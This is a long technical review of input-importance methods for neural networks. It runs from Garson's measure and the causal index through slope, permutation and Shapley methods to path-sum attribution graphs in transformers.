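They point out that saturation depends on a unit's whole weighted sum, including the bias and the input values, and not on each weight separately. In the example network, the correction makes the scores slightly less accurate. The true slope for x3 is always half the slope for x2, and the causal index reproduces this exactly, but the corrected scores are 0.92 and 1.52 respectively, a ratio of 0.61. Taken literally, the formula also fails for the sigmoid. Because the sigmoid is 0.5 at zero, an input with no connections would score half the sum of the output weights.

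| Measure | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal index, or connection weights | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Yoon's relative strength | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| Mak and Blanning, five tabulated cases | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| Connection weights with squashed weights | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Garson, both versions | 57% | 29% | 14% |

Mak and Blanning tried their measure on a decision about launching a new product, using judgements from 36 business students with an average of four years' work experience. The network had seven inputs and three hidden units. Their measure, Yoon's and Garson's all ranked the firm's position in its industry first. Their measure and Yoon's ranked the cost of developing the market second, while Garson's ranked the firm's financial strength second. Mak and Blanning attribute the difference to Garson's extra division. Cancellation between hidden units may explain it better, because their breakdown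 by hidden unit shows financial strength acting negatively through one unit and positively through another. Three methods that did not use this network, including an ordinary regression, ranked expected demand growth first. The true order was unknown, so we cannot tell from the study which ranking was right.

### The dispute in ecology

Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek (2003), in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*, compared seven methods on one empirical ecological data set. The methods included computing the partial derivatives of the output and Garson's measure, which they called "Weights". They found the partial derivatives the most useful. They judged that Garson's measure classified the inputs well but gave unstable results.

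Olden and colleagues replied in the same journal a year later that field data cannot show which method is accurate, because nobody knows the true importance of the variables. They instead generated many data sets with numerical relationships they had defined, trained networks on them, and compared each method's ranking of the variables with the true one. The average similarity was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Only connection weights consistently ranked all the predictors correctly, while the other methods found the first few important predictors or none. Garson's measure, which ecologists used most, performed worst.

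The objection to the 2003 comparison is sound, because a reviewer can use field data to judge whether a method is stable, informative or plausible, but a stable and plausible ranking can still be wrong. The simulation is a better test of accuracy, and the winning method clearly outperformed the others in it. How far that result applies to other data depends on the relationships the simulation included.

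A true ranking of all predictors requires a single true importance for each one. This importance is easy to define when the outcome steadily rises or falls with each predictor, as in a linear formula, where the size of the coefficient can serve as the importance. It is much harder to define for an input like x1, whose effect reverses, or for inputs that matter mainly in combination. In a water-treatment data set that Maier and colleagues studied, the turbidity of the raw water alone accounted for about 19 per cent of the variance in the turbidity of the treated water, and the dose of alum, a flocculant, alone accounted for about 7 per cent, but together they accounted for about 76 per cent. No ranking of single inputs describes this combined effect well, so simulations with one correct ranking tend to leave such cases out.

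A signed sum also works best when effects are steady and linear. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* (2020) notes that in a network with linear activation functions, the connection weights are the coefficients of the linear model. With S-shaped units, Maier and colleagues explain, a network that learns a linear relationship usually keeps its weights small, so its hidden units stay on the nearly straight part of their curves. Path products of opposite sign then offset each other. If training leaves an irrelevant input with path products of 3 and −3, the signed sum is correctly 0, but Garson's measure counts both connections as evidence of importance. Its poor result on linear data is therefore expected, and the version that drops the output weights also ignores half of each path.

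An informal test shows the same bias towards linear data. *Variable importance in neural networks*, a post on the statistics blog R is my friend, adds signs to Garson's measure and applies it to 10,000 simulated observations. The outcome was a linear function of eight inputs plus noise, and the scores closely matched the true coefficients. The blogger concluded that the network and the measure gave reliable information, but suggested trying data with quadratic terms and interactions. That would be a more useful test, since a signed sum can miss a symmetric quadratic effect entirely.

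### Later comparisons

Later results were less favourable to connection weights. Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, randomised each input's values in turn and measured the effect on the network. This method ranked the inputs at least as well as connection weights did on all their data sets.

In *Identifying the Relative Importance of Predictive Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Pires dos Santos, Dean and colleagues simulated trucks delivering raw materials to a Brazilian factory and trained networks to predict how long each truck stayed. They removed the 14 inputs one at a time to find out which were informative. Five could be removed without any loss of accuracy. They then trained 1,000 networks, kept the 50 most accurate, and scored each input by averaging the absolute values of its connection weights.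 The number of trucks in the queue had the highest score, which was set to 1. Four of the five uninformative inputs had the lowest scores. The fifth, the time taken to analyse a sample, scored 0.21, slightly higher than two informative inputs, which scored 0.20 and 0.18.

The method separated the two groups with only a small error. This may not be an error in the usual sense, because a network can respond to an input that does not improve its accuracy.

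By 2016, Maier and colleagues had reviewed six comparisons and concluded that no method was consistently accurate. The comparisons contradicted each other, possibly because each used data that suited certain methods. A method's results also depended on the network's structure and the particular weights it had after training. Maier and colleagues recommend using five methods together, including Garson's measure and connection weights. This is sensible if the user treats disagreement as a reason to look more closely. Averaging the five rankings would be a mistake, since three of the methods use only the weights and two of those three share the weakness of the signed sum.

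The 2018 paper that named the two popular measures correctly reports that Olden's had outperformed Garson's in various simulations, but it leaves out the conditions under which Olden's signed sum did well.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Both measures remain common in applied research, mostly as a short step after researchers have established the network's accuracy. They are attractive because they are convenient. *Prediction of speed of sound of deep eutectic solvents* describes weight-based methods as simpler and less computationally demanding than methods that perturb the inputs. For small networks the difference in computation is slight, because even thousands of reruns take very little computing.

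A measure's name no longer reliably identifies its formula. *Type 2 diabetes prediction without labs* (2026) adds up signed weight products along all paths through two hidden layers and takes the median over 50 networks. It attributes the calculation to Garson, but the formula is the causal index for a deeper network. Taking the median makes the scores more stable but does not correct cancellation that recurs in every network. *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* (2026) gives a "Garson" formula that combines absolute and squared input weights but contains no hidden-to-output weights. To know what a published "Garson" score means, a reader has to check the equation, and preferably the code.

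Some results agree with outside knowledge. *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols* (2025) used two current peaks to measure two similar compounds in a mixture. For each compound, Garson's measure gave more importance to that compound's own peak, as expected. This is an easy check because there were only two inputs to rank. *Optimizing sonication-assisted hydrodistillation of Cinnamomum tamala essential oil using response surface methodology* (2026) compared connection weights with a conventional statistical model of the oil yield. The top-ranked setting in the network also had the smaller p-value of the two ultrasound settings in the statistical model. This is limited support because a p-value measures the evidence that an effect exists, not its size.

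To choose the inputs of a simpler model, *A Precise Apple Quality Prediction Model Integrating Driving Factor Screening* (2025) combines connection weights with the loss of accuracy when each input is left out. The accuracy measure protects against deleting an input whose path products cancel, as long as a low weight score alone is not enough to remove it.

Hasan, Kassaee and colleagues (2026), in *Aerosolized Quercetin-Loaded Chia Seed Polysaccharide Nanoparticles*, trained networks with four inputs on 56 formulations of an inhalable drug carrier. They used both Garson's measure and permutation importance, which is the loss of accuracy when an input's values are shuffled. Permutation gave one input 53.3 per cent of the total importance, while the Garson scores were almost even, at 28.6, 27.3, 22.0 and 22.1 per cent. Such even scores carry little information. In an untrained network with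 random weights, each input would get 25 per cent on average, and with ten hidden units, the most that Hasan and colleagues tried, chance would typically shift a score by four or five percentage points. All four Garson scores are within four points of 25. Shuffling the targets and retraining, as Olden and Jackson proposed, would show whether the scores differ from those of a network that had learned nothing.

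## Measures that use slopes or change the inputs

Weights alone cannot show which hidden units are saturated, because that depends on the input values. Methods that also use data can take saturation into account. Some calculate the slope of the output at each data point. Others change or remove an input and measure the change in the output or the prediction error.

### Slopes at every data point

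The partial derivative method, which Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek used in 1995, calculates the exact derivative of the output with respect to each input for every case in the data. It includes the slopes of the hidden units, which the causal index leaves out. It gave the most complete results in the comparison by Gevrey and colleagues, which used data on brown trout nests.

A data set of 1,000 cases and five inputs gives 5,000 slopes, so a user has to summarize them, and every summary loses information. In three cases for the example network, x1 is −0.5, 0 and 0.5, while x2 stays at 0.5 and x3 at 0. The slopes for x1 are 1.21, 0 and −1.21, and those for x2 are 0.97, 1.57 and 0.97. The slopes for x3 are half those for x2.

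| Summary of the slopes | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 1.17 | 0.58 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.81 | 1.17 | 0.58 |
| Root mean square | 0.99 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Largest absolute value | 1.21 | 1.57 | 0.79 |
| Standard deviation | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

Like the causal index, the signed mean is wrong about x1, but here the cancellation is between cases instead of between paths. The next three summaries ignore sign and rank x1 between x2 and x3. That order depends on the data. Without the middle case, x1 ranks first by mean absolute slope, at 1.21 against 0.97 for x2. Such a ranking therefore describes a network together with a set of cases, and means little if the cases are unrepresentative.

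A 1994 paper by Zurada, Malinowski and Cloete, in *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, sets out the three unsigned summaries of the slopes. The root mean square suits a network trained to minimise squared error. The mean absolute value may be better when the slopes differ greatly in size, because squaring gives the largest ones more weight. Using the maximum makes it less likely that an input that matters in only a few cases will be overlooked, but a few noisy cases can also make an irrelevant input look important.

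The way slopes are combined across cases can change which input ranks first. Suppose that input A has a slope of 0.5 in each of 100 cases, and that input B has a slope of 10 in one case and 0 in the other 99. The mean absolute slope is 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B. The root mean square is 0.5 for A and 1 for B, and the maximum is 0.5 for A and 10 for B. If the one case is a dangerous fault in a plant, an engineer would want B ranked first.

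Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, treat the three summaries as members of one family. For N cases with slopes s_n, they compute

M_α = ((1/N) Σ_n |s_n|^α)^(1/α)

M_α is the mean absolute value of the slope when α is 1 and the root mean square when α is 2, and it approaches the maximum absolute value as α grows. Plotting M_α against α gives a curve for each input. The curve is flat if the size of the slope is the same everywhere, and climbs steeply if the input matters mainly in a small region, as B does. The curve is more informative than a single score, but it doesn't show where that region is.

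### Reading the mean and the spread together

NeuralSens, an R package, reports the signed mean, the standard deviation and the root mean square. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022), in *NeuralSens*, demonstrate it on 1,500 simulated cases of

Y = X1² − 0.5X2 + 0.1 × random noise

A third input, X3, has no effect. They trained a network with ten hidden units and obtained these summaries, rounded here to three decimals:

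| Input | Mean | Standard deviation | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | −0.005 | 1.945 | 1.945 |
| X2 | −0.486 | 0.067 | 0.490 |
| X3 | −0.003 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

X1 seems to matter as little as X3 when judged by the signed mean of its slope, but the slope's standard deviation shows that X1 is the strongest input. The true slope for X1 is 2X1, which has a standard deviation of 2 for these data, so the standard deviation calculated from the network is close to correct.

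Pizarroso and colleagues take an input to have no effect if the mean and standard deviation are both near zero, a linear effect if only the standard deviation is near zero, and a nonlinear effect if the standard deviation is large. They admit they have no settled threshold for "near zero".

A large standard deviation in an input's slope can reflect a curved effect or an interaction with another input, and the user needs a plot to tell them apart. In the example network's three cases, x2 never changes, yet its slope has a standard deviation of 0.29, entirely because x1 alters how strongly the output responds to x2. Even a product such as x1x2, which is a straight line in either input when the other stays fixed, has slopes that vary.

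Such a plot is often the method's most useful output. Pizarroso and colleagues trained a network on almost five years of daily records from Madrid to predict electricity demand from temperature and type of day. The slope for temperature was negative in winter, when colder days mean more heating, and positive in summer, when hotter days mean more air conditioning. In a signed average, these slopes would have offset each other and understated the effect of temperature.

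In *Construction of a Model for Water Purification Mechanisms in a River*, Aoyama, Kambe and colleagues (2007) used derivatives to study the Tama river in Tokyo. They concluded that sewage inflows caused the pollution and that the flowing river removed phosphorus but little nitrogen. They defended the model on the grounds that these results agreed with common sense, and Boger and colleagues defend the causal index in much the same way.

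### From slopes to a decision about an input

Engineers also use slopes to decide which inputs to drop, which requires a cut-off. Zurada's procedure puts inputs and outputs on common scales, takes each input's largest root-mean-square slope across the outputs, and sorts the inputs from the largest value to the smallest. The gap between two neighbouring inputs is the ratio of the larger value to the smaller. If the largest gap is more than twice any other, the procedure drops every input below it. In the example network's three cases, the ratios are 1.22 and 1.64, so it would drop nothing.

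In one test, the network had four inputs and two outputs. The first output depended on x1 and x2, and the second on x2 and x3. Each output had small slopes for two inputs, but only x4 had small slopes for both outputs. A new network trained without x4 reached the same accuracy in fewer training cycles. When the experimenters removed an input that should have been kept according to the method, the mean squared error stayed near 0.25, compared with a target of 0.001.

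A harder test had 20 inputs and noisy data. Seven inputs influenced the outputs, but two of them did so only slightly and ranked below some inputs that had no influence. The maximum gave no clear gap. The method thus separates strong inputs from the rest, but a weak real effect can be smaller than the slopes a network learns from noise.

For a network with one hidden layer, *Significance Tests for Neural Networks* (2019) derives how a weighted average of an input's squared slopes varies by chance in large samples. This gives a statistical cut-off to use instead of a gap. Because the slopes are squared, positive and negative values cannot cancel and make an input like x1 fail the test, as they would if the test used its summed path products.

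*Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) measures the slope of the training loss instead of the slope of the output. This works for networks with any kind of output. But with a squared error, the slope of the loss is proportional to the prediction error in each case, so an input can get a low score because the network predicts well, even if the output depends heavily on that input.

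### Whether the network's slopes are the true ones

A network can reproduce a function's values better than its slopes. Engelbrecht (1999), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Multilayer Neural Networks*, trained 50 networks from different starting weights on the function sin(2π(1 − z²)), whose slope he could calculate exactly. On test data, the average correlation between the networks and the truth was 0.992 for the values and 0.941 for the slopes. When the networks also had different training data, the figures were 0.961 and 0.928. These are good results, but the slope correlations would be just as high if the networks' slopes were all too small by the same factor.

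Pizarroso and colleagues trained 50 networks at each of three hidden-layer sizes (1, 10 and 20 units) on their simulated data. The slope summaries hardly differed among networks with enough hidden units to predict accurately. They infer that any sufficiently accurate network gives the same slopes, whatever its structure or starting weights. This is too general, because when inputs always move together, equally accurate networks can divide the slope between them differently.

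Like the causal index, the slopes depend on the units of the inputs, so comparing inputs requires a common scale. *NeuralSens* gives the slope of tanh as 1 − tanh(z) in its table of derivatives, but the correct formula is 1 − tanh²(z).

### Nudging an input

Someone who can run a network but cannot see its weights can estimate a slope by experiment. In *Neural Nets Tell Why*, Klimasauskas runs the network with one input raised slightly, then with it lowered by the same amount. The difference between the two outputs, divided by the difference between the two input values, approximates the slope.

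He illustrates the idea with a network that scores credit applications and rejects any below 0.5. An applicant scores 0.30. With 10 per cent more income the score is 0.60, and with 10 per cent less it is 0.15. Cutting expenses by 10 per cent gives 0.40, while owning a home instead of renting gives 0.31. Low income is therefore the main reason for this applicant's rejection, though for another applicant it might be renting.

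Klimasauskas warns that an input with no effect at one point may have a large effect elsewhere. He suggests enlarging the change in the input until the output changes, and reporting the two directions separately. In the example network, equal steps up and down from x1 = 0 lower the output by the same amount, so the difference between the two reruns is zero for steps of any size. Enlarging the change therefore reveals the input's effect only if the user also looks at each direction separately.

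Tiong Hwee Goh (not the A. T. C. Goh who restated Garson's measure) used such differences to study a network as a whole in *Semantic extraction using neural network modelling and sensitivity analysis* (1993). Goh looked for decision boundaries, the inputs with the largest effects, and exceptional cases in historical data. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe two indices from this work. The point sensitivity index follows an input across its whole range and peaks at the values where the input is decisive. The sensitivity causal index expresses the input's overall effect on an output and, unlike the causal index, doesn't use the weights.

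In the example network, with x2 at 0.5 and x3 at 0, the curve of absolute slopes for x1 peaks at about −0.38 and 0.38. If an output above 0.5 means "yes", the answer changes at about −0.45 and 0.45. The peaks are close to these decision boundaries, so an engineer could use them to find the boundaries approximately.

Goh also applied his method's causal index to subsets of the data and tested it on parity problems, in which the output is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1. With two inputs, raising the first raises the output if the second is 0 and lowers it if the second is 1, so the signed average over all the cases is zero. Splitting the cases by the value of the second input reveals the two opposite effects. In practice, it is difficult to know which input to split by.

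### Profiles and shuffled inputs

Lek's profile method varies one input across its range while holding the others at fixed values, such as their medians or other quantiles, and plots the output. Unlike slopes, it handles large changes in an input. The plot depends heavily on the fixed values. In the example network, the profile of x1 is a flat line at zero when x2 and x3 are 0, a hump when x2 is 0.5, and a trough of the same shape when x2 is −0.5.

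A partial dependence plot draws one curve for each case in the data, holding the other inputs at that case's values instead of at fixed values, and then averages the curves. If half the cases have x2 at 0.5 and half have it at −0.5, the hump and the trough cancel and the average is flat again. Plotting the curves separately avoids this. Both methods can combine input values that never occur together, and training does not constrain the network's output for such combinations.

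Permutation importance gives each input a score instead of a plot. The score is the rise in prediction error after shuffling that input's values among the cases. Suppose the three cases of the example network are the whole data set and the network's predictions are exactly right. Shuffling x1 then raises the mean squared error from 0 to 0.10 on average. Although x2 has the largest mean absolute slope, shuffling it does not change the error because x2 is 0.5 in every case.

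Both results are correct. The slope gives the effect of a unit change in the input, and permutation gives the loss when the input's actual values are shuffled. For a linear formula the two are closely related, because shuffling an input with coefficient a and standard deviation σ changes the output by a root mean square of about 1.4|a|σ. *¶ILCRO* (2020) proves that for networks whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and under further assumptions, the root-mean-square slope closely approximates permutation importance. The two rankings can differ when activation functions are curved or inputs have unequal spread.

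Adding random noise to an input is a milder version of the same test. Gevrey and colleagues found that it ranked the inputs well but gave unstable results. Repeating the test many times with new noise should reduce this instability.

Sobol' indices measure the share of the output's variance attributable to an input. In the formula from *NeuralSens*, without its noise, X1² has a variance of 2 and 0.5X2 has a variance of 0.25, so X1 accounts for 89 per cent and X2 for 11 per cent. These percentages are first-order indices, which measure only an input's effect averaged over the other inputs. In the example network, if x2 and x3 vary symmetrically around zero and independently of x1, the average output is zero for every value of x1, so the first-order index of x1 is zero. A total index, which adds the input's joint effects with others, would be above zero for x1.

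The simple division of variance assumes that the inputs are independent. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that several researchers have relaxed this assumption, and instead extends the indices to respect a known causal order among the inputs. Ochnio and de Angelis (2025) rank the parameters of a trained network using intervals instead of probabilities, with Sobol' indices for comparison. Intervals are attractive when nobody knows how likely the values within a range are.

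### Removing inputs and retraining

Permutation scrambles an input without retraining the network, so the network can't adjust to the loss. Removing the input and retraining shows whether the other inputs can replace it. Backward elimination starts with all the inputs and removes them one at a time, while forward selection starts with few and adds more. Pizarroso and colleagues object that both methods take a lot of computation and that the results may depend on the order of removal and the starting weights.

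Two shortcuts avoid retraining. One deletes an input's connections from the trained network, and the other fixes the input at its mean. Gevrey and colleagues obtained identical results from both, as expected if the inputs had a mean of zero, because deleting an input's connections has the same effect as setting it to zero. In their comparison, both shortcuts ranked above full stepwise retraining but below the derivatives. Kaashoek and van Dijk (2002) borrow an idea from linear regression and judge an exclusion by how much it reduces the share of the outcome's variance that the network explains.

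Boger and Guterman (1997), in *Knowledge extraction from artificial neural network models*, identify redundant inputs and hidden units to prune, and derive relationships between inputs and outputs to explain the network. Their example is the faulty LED display benchmark, in which a program has to recognise digits even though some segments of the display fail. Boger's later e-mail study uses the accuracy ranking to guide pruning, so an input like x1 is not removed just because its causal index is zero.

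### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide a single prediction among the inputs, whereas the methods so far mostly rank inputs over many cases. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* (2017) treats this division as a problem of causal inference that is hard even when the network's function is completely known.

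Integrated gradients repair the plain slope's blindness to large changes. The method needs a baseline, a reference input x′ with which to compare the actual input x. It follows the straight line from x′ to x, averages the slope for each input along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in that input:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂f/∂x_i along the line

The results for all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′), so saturation at the end point cannot hide a change that happened earlier on the line. At x1 = 1, x2 = 0.5 and x3 = 0, the example network's output is 0.08 and its slope for x1 is −0.31. Three baselines give very different explanations of this output:

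| Baseline (x1, x2, x3) | Output there | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | −0.42 | 0.50 |
| (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.92 | −0.84 | 0 |
| (−1, 0.5, 0) | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

With the second baseline, the whole fall in the output from 0.92 to 0.08 is attributed to x1, a change that the slope of −0.31 greatly understates. With the third, the output rises and then falls by the same amount along the line, so the contributions cancel again. A baseline should therefore represent a meaningful alternative, such as the normal operation of a plant.

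Shapley values, which come from game theory, address a different weakness of slopes. A slope measures the effect of changing one input while the others stay at their current values, so it misses the effect that input would have if the others were different. The Shapley method switches the inputs from the baseline to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output from switching each input. From the baseline (0, 0, 0), switching x1 first changes nothing, and then switching x2 raises the output by 0.08. Switching x2 first raises the output by 0.92, and then switching x1 lowers it by 0.84. The averages are −0.42 for x1 and 0.50 for x2, which match integrated gradients to two decimals here, but the two methods do not always match.

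The method doesn't require slopes, so it works for any model. Users often replace the single baseline with a background sample of real cases and average over it. This produces cases that mix values from the actual input with values from the sample, and these may be impossible in reality. For n inputs there are 2^n combinations of switched and unswitched inputs, so most software estimates the importance values instead of computing them exactly.

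### Requirements, costs and current practice

The amounts of computation below are for a network with 20 inputs and one output, and a data set of 1,000 cases. A run is one calculation of the output.

| Method | What it needs | Approximate cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarised slopes | Weights or automatic derivatives, scaled inputs | 1,000 runs and 1,000 backward passes | Large changes; flat points |
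| Nudging up and down | Access to the outputs, a step size | 40,000 runs | Opposite steps with equal effects |
| Profile, 50 values at 5 settings | Access to the outputs, fixed values | 5,000 runs | Settings that hide an interaction |
| Permutation, 10 shuffles | True answers for the cases | 200,000 runs | Inputs that stand in for each other |
| Removal with retraining | Training data and procedure | 20 trainings for the first removal | Varying results of training |
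| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | Derivatives, a baseline | 50,000 runs and backward passes | A badly chosen baseline |
| Exact Shapley values | Access to the outputs, a baseline | About a billion runs | Impossible mixed cases |

On a small network, even the 200,000 runs for permutation finish quickly. Computing time is a good reason to avoid exact Shapley values or repeated retraining on such a network, but not a good reason to prefer the causal index to slopes.

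A lack of software is now a weaker reason for not using slopes than it once was. *nn2poly* (2024) notes that NeuralSens works with several R packages for neural networks but not with TensorFlow or torch, two widely used deep learning systems. Both systems, however, calculate derivatives automatically as part of training, and a single backward pass gives the slopes of one output with respect to all the inputs.

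*Geometry-aware neural causal discovery for large-scale spatiotemporal systems* (2026) describes GeoDCD, a method that trains a network to predict the next state of many connected locations and then differentiates each prediction with respect to every location's current state. It condenses each set of derivatives into one unsigned strength, averages or adds the strengths over time, and ranks them or applies a threshold to draw a graph of influences. The paper interprets these strengths as sensitivities within the fitted model. Dropping the signs keeps positive and negative values from cancelling, but the graph then cannot show whether one location raises or lowers another's state.

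## Path sums in deep networks and language models

The causal index was developed for networks with one hidden layer of units with S-shaped activation functions. Later networks have many layers, and many use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. This unit computes g(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive weighted sum z unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

### Active paths in rectified networks

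A ReLU has only two slopes: 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. For two hidden layers and a linear output, the exact derivative is V D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁, where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices of the units' slopes. Multiplying this out gives one term for each path, its path product times the slopes of the hidden units along it. If all those units are on, the slopes multiply to 1 and the path product counts in full. If even one is off, the term is zero. Calling a path active when every hidden unit on it is on, we get

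∂y_k/∂x_i = Σ (path products of the active paths from x_i to y_k)

The causal index for the same network, V W₂ W₁, counts every path.

Take a network with one input x, hidden units a1 and a2 in the first layer, b1 and b2 in the second, and no biases:

- a1 = max(0, x) and a2 = max(0, 2x)
- b1 = max(0, 2a1 + a2) and b2 = max(0, a1 − a2)
- y = b1 + 5b2

At x = 1, the weighted sum entering b2 is 1 − 2 = −1, so b2 is off and the other three units are on.

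| Path | Path product | Active at x = 1? |
|---|---|---|
| x → a1 → b1 → y | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | Yes |
| x → a2 → b1 → y | 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 | Yes |
| x → a1 → b2 → y | 1 × 1 × 5 = 5 | No |
| x → a2 → b2 → y | 2 × (−1) × 5 = −10 | No |

The active paths add up to 4, which is the true slope, since y rises from 4 at x = 1 to 4.4 at x = 1.1. The causal index is the sum over all four paths, −1, so it has the wrong sign. It is wrong for other inputs too, because the slope is 4 for every positive x and 0 for every negative x.

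The problem gets worse with depth. If half the units in each layer are on, about half the paths through a network with one hidden layer are active. With ten hidden layers, only about one path in a thousand is active, so nearly all the terms in the plain matrix product come from inactive paths.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, show that without biases the output itself is a sum over active paths, each contributing its input value times its path product. They also tested how much of what a network learns lies in the on-off pattern of its units. They froze the patterns from different stages of training on image data, then trained new weights from random starting values. Networks with patterns from late in training generalised as well as an ordinary network, while those with early patterns did poorly. They conclude that these patterns, which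 the plain matrix product leaves out, hold almost all the information the network has learned.

### Adding up paths without listing them

A network with d_in inputs and L hidden layers of w units has d_in × w^L paths to each output. With 20 inputs and 100 units per layer, there are 2,000 paths for one hidden layer, 20 million for three and 2 × 10²¹ for ten, although the ten-layer network has only 92,100 weights.

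Nobody has to list the paths, because many of them share their final stretch. *Calculus on Computational Graphs*, a tutorial on backpropagation, explains that the algorithm merges paths at every node and so handles each connection exactly once. In the four-path network at x = 1, the backward pass goes as follows:

1. The output's slope is 1 with respect to the weighted sum entering b1, and 5 × 0 = 0 with respect to the one entering b2.
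2. For a1 the total is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, and for a2 it is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 1. Both units are on, so these totals pass through unchanged.
3. For x the total is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4.

The total at a unit already includes every path from that unit to the output, so the next step can use it without retracing each path. Replacing every slope by 1 in the same procedure gives the causal index. Computing the exact slope therefore requires only one extra run of the network, to find which units are on.

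Merging paths hides which route an influence took, so *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) keeps groups of paths separate. Each group is a linear function of the input that contributes only when all its units are active. In an image that a network classified as a fox, one group highlighted the eyes and another an ear.

### Transformers as sums of paths

Language models predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, by scoring every possible token. Nearly all are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text, and each layer adds its result to this vector. Attention heads copy information between positions. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) are ordinary networks with one hidden layer that process each position separately.

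Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, used the additive structure to split small transformers into paths. Let W_E turn tokens into vectors, let W_U turn vectors into scores, and let H₁ and H₂ stand for two attention layers. A model without MLPs computes

W_U (1 + H₂)(1 + H₁) W_E = W_U W_E + W_U H₁ W_E + W_U H₂ W_E + W_U H₂H₁ W_E

Each term on the right is a route from input to output that skips both layers, passes through one, or passes through both. If each layer has 12 heads, a route can pass through any one of them or skip the layer, which gives 13 × 13 = 169 routes for two layers and about 138 billion for ten. Elhage and colleagues found that in a two-layer model the routes through two heads contributed little to the predictions, so most of the terms could be ignored.

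The expansion is linear only if the attention patterns stay fixed. These patterns determine how much each position draws on the others. They depend on the text, and earlier heads can change them. Elhage and colleagues calculated the patterns separately. They also left out the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, because they could not interpret them.

### Attribution graphs

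A transcoder makes an MLP easier to analyse. It is a second network that learns to reproduce the MLP's output from its input, using many units of which only a few are active at a time. These units, called features, often respond to a recognisable concept. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used them to trace computations through MLP layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) extended the method with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later layers. One, trained for an 18-layer research model, had 10 million features, of which 88 were active per token on average. Another, for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million, of which 235 were active per token on average.

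For each prompt, they run the original model and hold its attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values that occur. They also add "error nodes" to make up the difference between the transcoder and the real MLPs. The only nonlinear parts left are the thresholds at which features switch on. The direct influence of an active feature s on a later feature t is then

A_st = a_s × w_st

where a_s is the activation of s, and w_st is a sum over all linear paths from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. Here w_st corresponds to a path sum like the causal index, while A_st is a contribution: how much s adds to the input of t on this prompt. The contributions, drawn as arrows between features, make up the attribution graph.

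On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph for the 18-layer model has two main routes to "basketball". One starts at "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of several sports. The other starts at features for Michael Jordan and raises the score for "basketball" while lowering the score for "football". When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features at the start of either route, the score for "basketball" changed a lot but the other route changed little, as expected from the graph.

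Even short prompts can give millions of arrows, so the researchers rank the features and keep the most influential. They take the absolute value of each arrow, scale these values so that those entering each node add up to 1, and sum the products along all paths to the output. This extends Garson's measure to many layers, and would give Garson's percentages if applied to the plain weights of a network with one hidden layer.

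### Virtual weights and interference

An attribution graph describes the model on one prompt. To describe it across all prompts, Ameisen and colleagues also compute virtual weights, which depend only on the trained weights. The virtual weight from feature s to feature t is the sum of the dot products between each vector that s writes into the residual stream and the vector that t reads from it. Virtual weights are the closest quantity in this work to the causal index.

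Many large virtual weights connect unrelated features, because millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions and their vectors overlap. If two such features are never active together, the weight between them never affects the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. For example, many of the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games led to features with no clear connection to games.

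The causal index can have a similar problem. In a network with more inputs and more outputs than hidden units, the matrix VW cannot take arbitrary values, so training cannot set each index independently, and some indices may be side effects of others.

The proposed correction multiplies each virtual weight V_st by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

TWERA_st = V_st × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

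In target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), E is the average over many tokens. A source with a virtual weight of 8 that is never active with the target has a corrected weight of 0, while a source with a virtual weight of 1 and an activation of 3 whenever the target is active has a corrected weight of 3. Mak and Blanning's average slopes were an earlier correction of the same kind, combining weights with data on how the network uses them.

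The correction gives misleading scores to inhibitory weights. If one feature always prevents another from switching on, the two are never active together, so the weight between them gets a score of 0 even though the inhibition is completely effective. Ameisen and colleagues also found that some tiny virtual weights got high scores, so joint activity can affect a score more than the weight itself does.

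*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measured interference directly in a one-layer transformer. Writing out every virtual weight expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters to 331 million. The largest weight on the direct route from the token "IN" to the output raised the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight made the prediction worse whenever it had any effect.

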